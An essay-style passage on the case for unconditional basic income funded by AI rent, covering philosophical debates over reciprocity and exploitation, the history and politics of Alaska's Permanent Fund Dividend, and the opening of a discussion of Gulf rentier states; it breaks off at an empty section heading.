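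The claim to natural resources is much older than Van Parijs. Thomas Paine made it in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795 and published in 1797. He held that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, and that farmers owned only the improvements they made to it. Because the improvements cannot be separated from the land, landowners ended up with both. Paine concluded that every owner of cultivated land owes the community a "ground-rent".

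Paine put England's total wealth at £1.3 billion and estimated that one-thirtieth of it, about £43 million, passed to heirs each year. Taking a tenth of each inheritance, and more when the heirs were distant relatives, would raise £5.67 million. This would give everyone £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. The £15 was about two-thirds of an average year's pay, according to Allègre. Both rich and poor would qualify, because Paine saw the money as a replacement for a lost inheritance, "not charity but a right". His plan was not a basic income, since a healthy person of 35 would get nothing. The radical Thomas Spence responded the same year with a plan to put land and housing under public ownership and divide about two-thirds of the rents equally among everyone, including infants.

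Paine had a second argument, which doesn't depend on land. Nobody could become rich alone on an island, he wrote, so personal property is "the effect of society", and its owners owe part of it back. This argument applies much more widely than the ground-rent, because it covers a factory or a software company as well as a field. It is also vaguer, because nobody can measure how much of a fortune came from living in society, while land has a market price apart from its improvements.

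Widerquist develops the argument about lost access with an example from Manhattan. In 1500, someone there without a house or work could build a cabin, gather firewood and live on fish from the river. In 2000, someone in the same position could not legally build even a shanty, because other people owned everything. Such people must work for an owner or go without, while owners may live without working. Widerquist defines reciprocity as the rule that government should not favor one group over another, and he thinks this arrangement breaks it. An unconditional income would restore the choice that private ownership took away. He would base the amount on what each person has lost, not on how much a land tax raises.

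This shows that existing societies apply the duty to work unequally, but not how to correct the inequality. White would make the rich contribute. Widerquist replies that White's scheme would require at least a dozen new policies, including work tests for the wealthy and near-confiscatory inheritance taxes. He asks why anyone should insist that no poor person live without working if governments are not going to force idle heirs to work. His reply is strong in practice, but a defender of White can still say that tolerating one group of free riders is no reason to add another.

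The compensation argument is also limited, since it might justify a bare subsistence income but not a comfortable one. Paine observed that supporting a person by hunting takes ten times as much land as by farming, so only a small part of today's population could live as Widerquist's Manhattan fisherman did. Each person has therefore lost only a share of a meager living.

Widerquist also disputes that workers lose overall. People who can afford to refuse bad jobs stop competing for them, which forces employers to pay more. Low-paid workers might gain more from higher wages than they lose in tax, though he grants that highly paid workers probably would not.

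Part of the disagreement comes from the word "exploitation". The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar says that A exploits B if A is better off, and B worse off, than they would have been without each other. In the ten-person example, the surfer gains 8 and the workers lose money to him, so he exploits them. By the same test, a landlord who charges for land he did nothing to create is also an exploiter. Widerquist (2024), in *Who Exploits Who?*, objects that van Donselaar draws most of his conclusions from two-person stories with very particular assumptions about what each person wants.

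White, the best-known critic of paying surfers, later moved some way toward his own critics. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2011), he found that three replies to the objection, one of which appeals to inherited assets, are powerful when combined. He added that there might be other reasons of justice for imposing conditions. He also defended an unconditional income as protection against domination, or living at the mercy of someone else's power, in an interview described in Derbyshire's *Unconditional income and republican freedom*.

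### Unpaid work and unenforceable duties

Many people without a paid job raise children, nurse relatives or run local clubs. White counts such work as a contribution. He has considered a "participation income", proposed by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which would go to people who do paid work, care, training or community service. Noguera (2004), in *Citizens or Workers?*, argues that if a participation income consistently recognized everything useful that people do, it would differ little from a basic income.

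He may be right about most recipients. But the reply shows only that there are few surfers, and gives no reason to pay them. The choice then depends on whether paying them does more harm than screening them out. Officials who look for surfers have to ask everyone else to prove they are caring for someone, and some of those people will give up and lose money they deserve. Allègre, who thinks reciprocity matters, proposes that the state presume it, paying first and imposing sanctions only when someone is plainly refusing to contribute.

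Someone can also believe that surfers do wrong and still oppose a work test. Sticker (2025), in *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World*, argues from Kant's ethics that people have a duty to be useful to others, but that this is a duty of personal morality, which nobody may enforce from outside. A basic income would help people fulfill it, since they could do useful things that no employer pays for. Many other duties are not enforced either. For example, we don't fine people for ingratitude, though it is a fault. White's supporters would answer that refusing to pay someone is different from fining him.

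### Whose work pays for the surfer if the money is AI rent

All of these arguments assume an economy that depends on labor. In *Exploitation and UBI (Mandatory Participation on Trial, Part 7)*, Widerquist writes that the exploitation objection assumes most of what people buy with a basic income takes labor to produce, so recipients benefit from work without being obliged to do any. AI could weaken this assumption by changing both how a government raises the money and how much labor goes into what recipients buy.

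In the ten-person example, the surfer's 8 came out of workers' pay. A tax that fell only on AI rent would leave the data center running and its engineers' salaries unchanged, so no worker would give up wages to support a surfer.

The surfer would still spend the money on haircuts and restaurant meals. The barber gets the full price, but society uses people's working hours to supply someone who contributes none. This part of the complaint would shrink as machines took over more production. White seems to give it little weight, since he accepts unconditional payments from natural resources, and people spend that money on haircuts too. On his view, a good deal depends on whether AI wealth is more like a natural resource or the product of somebody's work.

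### Land or invention

Paine distinguished the earth, which nobody made, from the improvements people make to it. By that distinction, AI is nearly all improvement, because identifiable people designed the chips, built the data centers and wrote the software.

A government can tax rent without discouraging investment, but it doesn't follow that the rent belongs to the public. Suppose a singer would perform for $100 and the audience gladly pays $1,000. She would still perform if the government took $900 in tax, but many people would say she deserved the money. An inventor can make the same claim to a surplus, unlike a landowner who has done nothing to the land.

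However, an inventor's contribution depends on how long everyone else would otherwise have waited for the invention. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly presented a similar device he had invented independently. The Chamberlens' contribution was to have forceps about a century early, and their secrecy kept most of the benefit from everyone else. If rival companies develop similar AI systems within months of each other, each contributes only those months, and it is hard to see how that would justify any of them earning a fortune for decades.

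As AI wealth ages, it will also become more like the fishing gear that White's castaways inherited from people who were gone. If machines built by one generation still earn large sums after its members have died, the heirs will have no better claim to have invented those machines than anyone else. Paine wanted to collect his ground-rent at inheritance because that would disturb no present owner, and he accepted that heirs rightfully owned the improvements to the land. A tax on inherited AI fortunes would have a further justification, since it would fall on people who had not invented the machines.

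### The claim from common knowledge

Sanders based his bill on the idea that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop this idea more carefully, calling it the global tree of knowledge. They argue that science is a shared practice lasting many generations, and that those who take from it should give something back. They add that almost everyone helps produce knowledge today, by teaching, mining minerals, paying taxes or keeping the trains running, and that people who contribute to a joint effort should get some return.

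This reverses the surfer objection. White's principle requires people who take from a common effort to contribute to it. If AI companies took from the common stock of knowledge, they owe the public, and a dividend pays people for what they have already contributed. Even the surfer might have contributed, through online posts that ended up in the training data.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must give something back for benefits they never asked for. If neighbors broadcast entertainment over a public address system, he argued, someone who enjoys it does not owe them a day's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

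In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. Even at very low assumed wages, they estimated that the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, concludes from such figures that the training material provides most of a model's value and that the work inside companies like OpenAI is incidental by comparison. That doesn't follow, because the cost of replacing something doesn't measure how much it adds to a particular product. Rewriting all the world's physics would cost an enormous amount, and every bridge depends on physics, but nobody thinks that bridge builders owe most of their income to physicists.

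The economics also pose a difficulty because, as Williams points out, the companies all reuse the same public data. An input that every competitor can get for free gives none of them an advantage, and if it were all they needed, competition would pass its value on to customers through lower prices. Companies earn rent from what their rivals can't get. The shared stock of knowledge may be a good reason for everyone to benefit from AI, but it does not explain why one company earns more than another.

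Williams compares the training of AI models to enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common land into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Villagers could no longer graze cows on enclosed land, but people can still use an encyclopedia after a model has learned from it, so Widerquist's argument from lost access doesn't apply directly. Williams answers that large amounts of machine-written "slop" damage the communities that create and check knowledge. People would lose something real if Wikipedia's volunteers gave up or if journals could not cope with fake submissions.

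Even if the argument from common knowledge is sound, it doesn't settle who should be paid or in what form. The writers whose books the companies used have the most specific claim, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for paying everyone, partly because nobody could trace each person's contribution. That would mean paying people in every country. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) likewise denies that the country hosting an AI company has the only legitimate claim to its profits. The Sanders fund's first payment of about $1,030 per American would shrink to about $44 each if it were divided among the world's 8 billion people. Someone who defends a national dividend by appealing to humanity's knowledge needs another reason to limit it to one country, such as the taxes and laws that made the companies possible.

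The return need not be cash either. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI to a public library and concludes that tools trained on public knowledge should not be available only to those who can pay. Allègre's view of common property also supports access, since access to AI is a right to use, while a dividend is a right to income. However, free access would do little for someone who needs to pay rent.

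### A duty to work where nobody wants the work

White argues that people must share the work if guaranteeing everyone an income requires it. On this argument, the duty to contribute lapses where machines produce enough. White also makes the duty conditional on decent opportunities to contribute, which would excuse people even earlier, as soon as they could find no useful job. Requiring them to work anyway would mean inventing tasks that help nobody.

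The harder case is a society that needs some work but not much. Suppose that only two of the eight jobs in the example remain, both in nursing homes, while machines produce everything else. Under a basic income, two people would work full time and eight would be free. Under White's principle, all ten should share the nursing, each working one day a week. This seems fairer if the work is unpleasant. But people cannot all learn to be nurses for one day a week, and it may be simpler to pay two willing nurses very well. They would have no complaint if they preferred the job to the free time.

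Van Parijs's argument also has a problem here. Two jobs that pay 30 but that employers could fill at 20 carry a total rent of 20, or 2 for each person. Desperate jobseekers might accept 10, which would raise the rent to 40, or 4 each. Both amounts are less than the original 8. Scarce jobs would support the smallest payments just when people most needed them, so his theory would have to rely on the rent from machines and on inherited wealth, both of which White was always more willing to share.

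### What people feel about paying those who don't contribute

Philosophers can show that a payment is justified without persuading voters to support it. Allègre cites the World Values Survey, which asks national samples whether they agree that work is a duty toward society. The average share who agreed across 79 countries was 70 percent, and agreement fell below half in only five: Russia, Andorra, New Zealand, Ukraine and Armenia. He infers that institutions should respect the norm of reciprocity, and that voters will support more generous help if they see no free riding.

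The figure gives Andorra the same weight as countries a thousand times its size, but the agreement is still strikingly broad. It is less clear what this implies for a dividend, because the question did not mention payments. A person can believe both that everyone should work and that everyone should get a share of the country's oil, just as most people think that a retiree may keep her dividends and that her grown son should get a job. The respondents also live in societies that need workers, and their view might change if employers stopped hiring.

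The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five things people consider when judging who deserves help: how far the recipients are to blame for their need, how great the need is, whether they seem grateful and compliant, whether they belong to the same group, and whether they have contributed or will. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argues that people make much of this judgment quickly and intuitively, sorting recipients into the unlucky and the lazy. Christina Fong, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis trace the pattern to what they call strong reciprocity, people's readiness to help those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off. They use it to explain why voters who would gain nothing from welfare can still support it generously for people who try to find work.

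By these standards, a worker who has lost a job to AI seems deserving, because the worker was not at fault and had contributed for years. The surfer seems undeserving on both counts. But people apply these standards to someone who asks for help, and may not apply them to an owner collecting a dividend.

Laboratory games test whether the origin of money affects how people share it. In a dictator game, one participant receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. People generally keep more when they have earned the money, for example by answering test questions, than when the experimenter simply gives it to them. They seem to regard unearned money as less fully theirs, which suggests that voters would share a public windfall more readily than their own wages.

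AI rent fits neither version neatly. Most voters would see it as money they had not earned, but the companies' founders, engineers and investors believe they earned it. A game closer to the political question would let a third person divide money that one participant had earned partly by using material written by others. The results would probably depend on how hard the earner seemed to have worked and whether the writers had agreed to the use of their material.

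Surveys on basic income could test separately how the source of the money and the conduct of the recipients affect support. Pollsters might describe the same monthly payment to all respondents, but tell half that income tax would fund it and the other half that shares in AI companies would. Within each half, some would hear that the payment goes to all adults, and others that it goes only to adults who work, study or care for someone. If people think as White does, this condition should raise support a good deal when the money comes from wages and much less when it comes from shares. If it raised support equally in both cases, people would be objecting to idleness itself, and calling the payment a dividend would not win them over.

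## The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. The Permanent Fund Dividend has no work requirement, minimum age or income limit. The money comes from investments that the state bought with oil revenue, which makes Alaska the closest American precedent for a dividend from AI wealth. The payments are modest. Goldsmith (2010), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, calculated that the 2009 payment of $1,305 added about 3 percent to the average Alaskan's income.

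### How the fund pays the dividend

The money originally came from a huge oil field discovered in 1967 on state-owned land near Prudhoe Bay. Alaska's entire budget was $124 million in 1969. In the 1981 fiscal year the state received $3.7 billion from oil, or $13,632 for each adult, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Oil supplied 89 percent of the state's revenue at the time.

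Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment sends at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and some related income to the fund. The state may only invest this principal, but the legislature may spend the earnings. Goldsmith estimates that the deposits save only about a tenth of the state's oil revenue, because the large sums the state collects in taxes on the industry don't go into the fund.

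Oil prices rose sharply after the Iranian Revolution of 1979, and in 1980 the legislature repealed the personal income tax. Alaskans therefore stopped paying for the state government out of their wages about two years before they received the first dividend.

People of any age qualify for the dividend if they lived in Alaska for all of the previous year and intend to stay. They have to apply every year, and special rules cover students and members of the armed forces who are away. About 95 percent of the population receives the payment.

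For more than three decades, the state set the amount by a formula, which the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes in three steps. The state added up the fund's net income over the last five years and took 21 percent of the total. It set aside half of that for dividends and divided the half equally among everyone who qualified:

Dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × E ÷ N

where E is the five-year total and N is the number of recipients. If the fund earned $2 billion a year, E would be $10 billion, and 600,000 recipients would get $1,750 each. If it earned nothing in the fifth year, the payment would fall only to $1,400.

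Since 2016, governors and legislators have set the amount in the yearly budget instead. The table shows the payment in selected years, with the amounts for 1984 to 2009 taken from Goldsmith and the amount for 2022 from Schena (2026), *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

| Year | Payment per person | How officials set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
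| 2008 | $3,269 | Formula, plus $1,200 for high fuel costs |
| 2009 | $1,305 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto of about half the formula amount |
| 2022 | More than $3,200 | Yearly budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yearly budget: a $1,000 dividend and $200 for energy costs |

### Equal shares for newcomers

The legislature first planned to pay long-term residents more. A 1980 law promised each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050, and someone who had lived there for one year would have received $50. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in 1982 before the state had paid anyone. The legislature quickly replaced it with equal payments for adults and children.

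Alaska had defended the larger payments partly as a reward for past contributions. The Court held that this was not a legitimate state purpose. If length of residence could determine a dividend, the majority asked, could it also determine university tuition, access to government jobs or tax rates? The majority also quoted state Representative Randolph, who pointed out that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers. Justice Brennan added in a concurring opinion that an 18-year-old is as much a citizen as a 55-year-old, and that years of residence are a poor measure of what someone has done for the state.

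Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. She thought it could be reasonable to reward people for past hardship or service, and objected only that Alaska's plan gave people who moved there from other states an inferior status.

After *Zobel*, the claim to a dividend depended on membership. A resident who meets the one-year rule is owed as much as a pioneer, while a pipeline engineer living in Texas is owed nothing, regardless of what they did for Alaska's oil industry. An American AI dividend on the same principle would pay a recent arrival as much as someone who had built AI models for twenty years, and nothing to people abroad whose writing had helped train those models. The Court did not consider whether a state could require recipients to work, so its ruling does not resolve the dispute about Rawls's surfers.

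### Hammond's prediction

Jay Hammond, the Republican governor who proposed both the fund and the dividend, was a commercial fisherman from a small village. According to Goldsmith, Hammond had seen most of the profit from publicly owned fish go to people outside Alaska. When oil revenue soared, government workers, construction firms and people with cheap state loans gained the most from the extra spending. Hammond thought equal cash payments would make sure everyone benefited.

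He also expected people who received a dividend to guard the fund against politicians. If a legislator wanted to spend the fund's money on a dam, the builders would support it, and other residents would hardly notice the loss or have a reason to object unless it reduced their dividends. If the legislature took $1 billion out of a fund that earned 8 percent a year, income would fall by $80 million a year and, under the old formula, each of 600,000 people would eventually lose about $70 a year. Voters could see even this small loss and blame someone for it. The 1980 law's stated purposes included "increased awareness and involvement by the residents" in managing and spending the fund.

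The state's lawyers made nearly the opposite prediction in *Zobel*. They argued that under equal dividends, residents would demand the highest possible return at once, even if that required risky investments and faster drilling, because each person's share would shrink as the population grew. They claimed that larger payments for longer residence would give people a reason to think ahead.

The fund's later history fits Hammond's forecast better. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Goldsmith credits the dividend with creating a group of people who defend the fund, and contrasts Alaska with Alberta, Canada, where special interests controlled how a similar oil fund invested its money.

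But other causes could explain the growth. The constitution already protected the principal, and the legislature cannot remove that protection without the voters' consent. The legislature also moved an extra $900 million into the fund in fiscal 1981, before anyone had received a dividend. A better test of Hammond's argument is what happened when the state ran short of money and its politicians turned to the fund's earnings.

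### The 1999 vote and the 2016 veto

In September 1999, legislators asked voters in an advisory vote whether to use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83 percent voted no. In a statement in the Alaska Legislature's records, opponents of a measure of this kind asked voters whether they trusted government to spend $500 of their dividend better than they would, and warned that passage "would let politicians spend your Permanent Fund's earnings".

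The result is good evidence for Hammond's view, because voters stopped politicians from using money that the constitution allowed them to use. It doesn't show whether voters were protecting the fund or their own payments, since both were reasons to vote no.

The 2016 veto separates the two motives better. Oil prices had collapsed, and the state expected a deficit of about $3 billion. The legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker cut this to $695.65 million, which reduced the payment to $1,022. The other $666 million stayed in the fund's earnings account, where it could be invested, so someone who cared only about the fund would have had little reason to complain. Walker said the cut was needed so that dividends could continue (Associated Press, 2017).

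The Economic Security Project's *Crosstabulations* (2017) show how 1,004 Alaska voters surveyed in the spring of 2017 felt about Walker. Among those who said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference in their lives, 28 percent felt positive about him and 40 percent negative. Among those who said it had made little or no difference, 46 percent felt positive and 23 percent negative. Voters who said it had made some difference felt much the same about him as those who said it had made little or none.

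These figures suggest that Walker lost support mainly among people who relied on the dividend. But these people also tend to have lower incomes and may have disliked him for other reasons. Anger about the veto may also have led some people to rate the dividend as more important in the phone interview.

Among voters who said that nobody should ever touch the fund's principal, 35 percent also felt negative about Walker, compared with 16 percent of those who saw the principal as a rainy-day fund. Walker had not touched the principal, but voters who wanted it left alone may have seen any change to the dividend as a first step toward spending it, or may not have distinguished between the fund and the payment. If many people don't make that distinction, the dividend can still protect the fund, but it will also make prudent decisions unpopular when they reduce the payment.

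People had been much calmer when the stock market reduced their dividends. The formula payment fell by 37 percent in 2009, and Goldsmith wrote the next year that fluctuations had not been a concern because people understood that the dividend followed the fund's earnings. When Walker cut the dividend by 49 percent, he was soon taken to court. People seem to have cared less about the size of the loss than about a politician having caused it.

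### The end of the formula

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued to restore the missing money. The 1976 amendment puts the fund's income in the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that these words allowed the legislature to set up dividends that needed no yearly approval and that no governor could veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017. Apart from listed exceptions, Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its drafters wanted legislators to compare all the claims on public money each year. The court concluded that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for money leaving it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" do.

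This made the dividend easier to cut than many Alaskans had believed. If the legislature approves no money for it, nobody gets paid, whatever amount the formula gives. In 2010, Goldsmith wrote that the dividend's only guarantee was its popularity, and that no legislator would propose a cut for fear of losing every later election. Six years later, a governor cut it by half, and the legislature met but did not vote on overriding him. Popularity protected the dividend less than Goldsmith had expected, and Sanders's AI dividend, which would also need approval every year, would have no stronger guarantee.

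Cutting the dividend hurt Walker politically. He gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018, and Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends, won the governorship. The dividend was not the only reason, as Walker was an independent in a three-way race and his lieutenant governor had just resigned. But Dunleavy could not restore the formula. He proposed a budget with a full dividend, no new taxes and $1.6 billion in cuts. The legislators, whom voters had also elected, refused to cut that much and kept the dividend low.

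In 2018, before Walker left office, legislators passed a law allowing the state to withdraw a set share of the fund's average value each year. The share was first 5.25 percent and later 5 percent, the same rate Sanders would use for his AI fund. The withdrawal pays for both government and dividends, but the law does not set how much goes to each. This arrangement is close to what voters rejected in 1999, though it also introduced a limit on yearly spending. A later legislature could change that limit because it is set by ordinary law.

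Hammond expected dividend recipients to guard the fund. His prediction has held for the principal, which nobody has spent, and it held for the earnings for a long time, until the state needed money badly enough. By 2026 the fund was sending the state $3.8 billion a year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News. That comes to about $6,300 for each dividend recipient, of which each received $1,200.

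### A share for owners

The 2017 survey is also the best evidence on how Alaskans think about the dividend. The Economic Security Project, an American group that promotes cash payments, commissioned it with support from the Omidyar Network. The pollster's memo, *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017), reports that 84 percent agreed that "as owners of the Alaska Permanent fund", residents are entitled to an equal share of its earnings, while 5 percent disagreed. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Program* (Knapp, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1984) reports that 78 percent agreed in a University of Alaska survey of 1,014 adults in 1984.

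The pollster made it easy to agree by telling people they were owners before asking what owners deserve. Answers to other questions are more convincing because those questions did not mention ownership. When asked about several groups of recipients, 74 percent favored paying millionaires and 93 percent favored paying children. Few people would support sending welfare checks to millionaires, so most Alaskans apparently don't see the dividend as help for the needy.

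Alaskans also seem to like that the dividend helps people in trouble, as long as it doesn't single them out. When the pollster asked for the best reasons to protect the dividend, equality and fairness ranked near the top, along with help for struggling families, which almost three-quarters rated as highly persuasive. Fewer, 60 percent, said the same about the dividend helping "the poor and needy" the most.

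In 2017, 43 percent agreed that many people had spent a large part of their payments on things like liquor or drugs, while 32 percent disagreed. In 1984, 87 percent said that how people spend the payment should not determine whether the program continues. Those respondents seemed to treat it more like a shareholder's dividend than a handout.

A minority still thinks a person's claim to the dividend should depend on time spent in Alaska. Thirty-five years after *Zobel* struck down dividends based on length of residence, 27 percent of respondents opposed paying people who had lived in the state for only a year and a half.

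None of the questions mentioned people who could work but choose not to, so the survey can't show whether Alaskans would be willing to support them. Alaskans may rarely think about such people, because hardly anyone can give up work for $1,000 or $2,000 a year. Only 1 percent of employed voters said that a dividend of $3,000 per person would make them work less, but 20 percent said that $12,000 would. If an AI dividend grew that large, people might start to notice who had stopped working, and Alaska's long acceptance of a small payment would be a poor guide to their reaction.

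### An income tax to keep the dividend

In 2017, the pollster asked half the sample to suppose that the state would soon be unable to pay for its current services. Respondents could choose to keep the dividend and pay income taxes, or end the dividend and pay none. The Economic Security Project's *What a New Survey from Alaska Can Teach Us about Public Support* (2017) reports that 64 percent chose to keep the dividend and pay the tax. In the 1984 survey, when the pollsters asked almost the same question, 29 percent did.

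The change is far too large to be due to chance, though the first survey covered adults and the second voters. In 1984 the dividend was two years old, and a third of Alaskans doubted that it would last. Many also remembered paying income tax until shortly before. By 2017 a generation had grown up with the dividend and no income tax. Goldsmith describes the same change, from a temporary handout of cash in good times to "a personal and permanent entitlement".

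Self-interest explains some of the support. If the state paid each person $1,500 and taxed income at 3 percent, a family of four with an income of $60,000 would receive $6,000 and pay $1,800, while a single person earning $200,000 would receive $1,500 and pay $6,000. Keeping the dividend was most popular among people with lower incomes. But even among households with incomes over $100,000, 58 percent preferred to keep it, according to BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017).

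The question offered only two extreme choices, with no option to keep a smaller dividend, so the pollster also asked whether people preferred halving the dividend or each of several new taxes (Harstad Research, *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey*, 2017). People preferred every tax to the cut. The most popular option, by four to one, was to reduce tax credits for oil companies, which voters would not pay for directly. But they also preferred a statewide sales tax by two to one, even though most of them would have had to pay it.

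Poll answers about the dividend depend a good deal on whether the question mentions services. In 2021, AARP, which represents older Americans, asked its members in Alaska about capping dividends to balance the budget and "maintain state services". Supporters of the cap outnumbered opponents by 15 percentage points, and supporters of a graduated income tax outnumbered opponents by 18. Many older people have no children at home, so their households receive fewer dividends and lose less from a cap than large families do. A poll about Dunleavy's budget had the opposite bias. The Peninsula Clarion reported that the question mentioned a full dividend and $1.6 billion in savings, but none of the services that would lose money.

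The legislature has done the opposite of what voters in the 2017 survey preferred. That year ITEP, a tax research institute, analyzed a bill that would have combined a smaller dividend with an income tax of up to 7 percent, but the bill failed in the state senate. Since then Alaska has had smaller dividends and no income tax.

People may have been less willing to pay a tax than they told the pollster. Cutting the dividend is also easier procedurally, because the legislature only has to approve less money, while a new tax needs a new law. The people who would pay most under an income tax may also have more influence than the families who lose most from a smaller dividend. A $1,000 cut takes the same amount from a child in a poor village as from an oil executive, and nothing from people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere.

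### The dividend or the schools

Alaska has no income tax, so dividends and public services compete for the same money. Each extra $100 on the dividend costs the state about $60 million. In 2026, war in the Persian Gulf raised oil prices and gave Alaska an estimated $600 million in extra revenue. Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, reported that schools would get $115 million of surplus revenue. The legislature also added $200 for energy costs to the $1,000 dividend. The governor's office, in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), reported nearly 600,000 recipients, so the energy payment cost almost $120 million. The legislature could have roughly doubled the schools' bonus by giving them that money instead.

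Hammond wanted citizens to watch the fund, but a voter who watches only the payment may punish a politician for protecting schools. This is the main reason to doubt that the dividend improves accountability. The state announces the payment as a single figure every year, while a decline in the schools is harder to see and may take years to show up in test results.

People who follow that figure don't always follow the decisions behind it. Goldsmith mentions a law that made slightly more people eligible and so reduced everyone else's dividend a little. The public watched for obvious threats to the dividend, such as Walker's veto, and did not notice this smaller cut.

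Still, voters can defend the dividend without favoring it over schools. Most voters in the 2017 survey wanted to keep the payment and raise taxes, which would have protected both. In his column *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, argues that cutting dividends to fund the government makes life harder for middle- and lower-income families. On this view, legislators created the choice between a child's dividend and the child's school by refusing to tax.

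Without the dividend, the state might not have spent the money on schools. Goldsmith thought it would most likely have gone to construction, which would have increased inequality and created fewer jobs than the dividend. He was writing when oil revenue still covered the budget. Now that the fund's earnings pay for much of the government, a smaller dividend is more likely to help schools, though legislators could also use the savings to avoid a tax.

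Alaskans had little faith in their legislators to spend public money well. In 1984, 75 percent agreed that giving money directly to residents was better than letting the legislature decide how to spend it. Distrust like this can make people watch their government more closely, but it can also make them give up on public services and settle for the cash.

### The missing comparison

There appears to be no credible estimate of how the dividend has affected voter turnout or political attitudes. Goldsmith (2012), in *The Economic and Social Impacts of the Permanent Fund Dividend on Alaska*, wrote that nobody had systematically examined the dividend's political effects since shortly after the program began. A later review by the economist Mouhcine Guettabi, described in Alaska Business' *What We Know About the Effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2019), covers employment, spending,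 inequality, health and crime, but not politics.

The dividend's effects are hard to measure mainly because nearly everyone in Alaska gets it, so there is no similar group of Alaskans without it. Comparing Alaska with other states doesn't solve the problem, because Alaska also began to earn huge sums from oil and repealed its income tax in the five years or so before the first dividend.

The full-year residency rule allows a better comparison. Someone who moved to Alaska in late December could qualify for a dividend a year earlier than someone who arrived in early January. Unless people timed their moves to get the money, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a researcher could compare how many in each registered and voted. This would measure the effect of receiving one payment, but not any effect of living in a state where almost everyone expects a dividend and politicians know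 it, which is the effect Hammond was counting on.

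## The Gulf monarchies: benefits without income tax

Alaska already had elections, courts and a free press when its oil money arrived. In the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), oil money went to ruling families who faced few such checks. They spent part of it on free schools and hospitals, cheap electricity and government jobs for their citizens, and none of the six taxes personal income today. Many scholars describe this as a bargain in which citizens take the benefits and leave politics to the rulers. If they are right, people who receive an unconditional payment could lose their influence over the government that pays it.

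### The theory of the rentier state

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of the rentier state, a state that regularly receives large rents from abroad. The economist Hazem Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani developed it in their edited book *The Rentier State* (1987).

In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) defines a rentier state as one where rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people work to produce them, and the government receives them directly. The Arab oil states fit this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budgets, while no more than 2 to 3 percent of their workers produced or distributed it. Beblawi stresses that the rent comes from abroad because a domestic landlord can collect rent only if his tenants produce enough to pay it, while oil rent keeps arriving even if hardly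 anyone in the country produces anything else.

In the political part of the theory, a ruler who lives on taxes needs money from people who can hide it or refuse to pay, and may have to offer them a say in return. A ruler whose money comes from foreign oil buyers has no such need. Beblawi concludes that people who pay virtually no tax demand much less political participation. An oil-funded ruler also hands out benefits, which gives citizens something to lose, and can afford a large police force. The lack of open opposition in a rich oil state is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

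Luciani counted a state as living on rents if oil or other foreign sources supplied more than 40 percent of its revenue and its spending was a substantial share of the economy. Saudi Arabia still qualified in 2024, when oil brought in about 60 percent of government revenue. Alaska, with 89 percent in 1981, would have qualified if it were a country, yet Alaskans kept voting politicians out of office. Luciani's definition identifies places where the theory might apply, but it doesn't measure how much power citizens have.

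A state can replace oil with other income and still depend on rent. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) also treats returns on sovereign wealth funds, revenue from trade routes such as the Suez Canal, foreign aid and land sales as rent. It argues that the rentier model persists in the region, disagreeing with the Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier".

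### Benefits for citizens only

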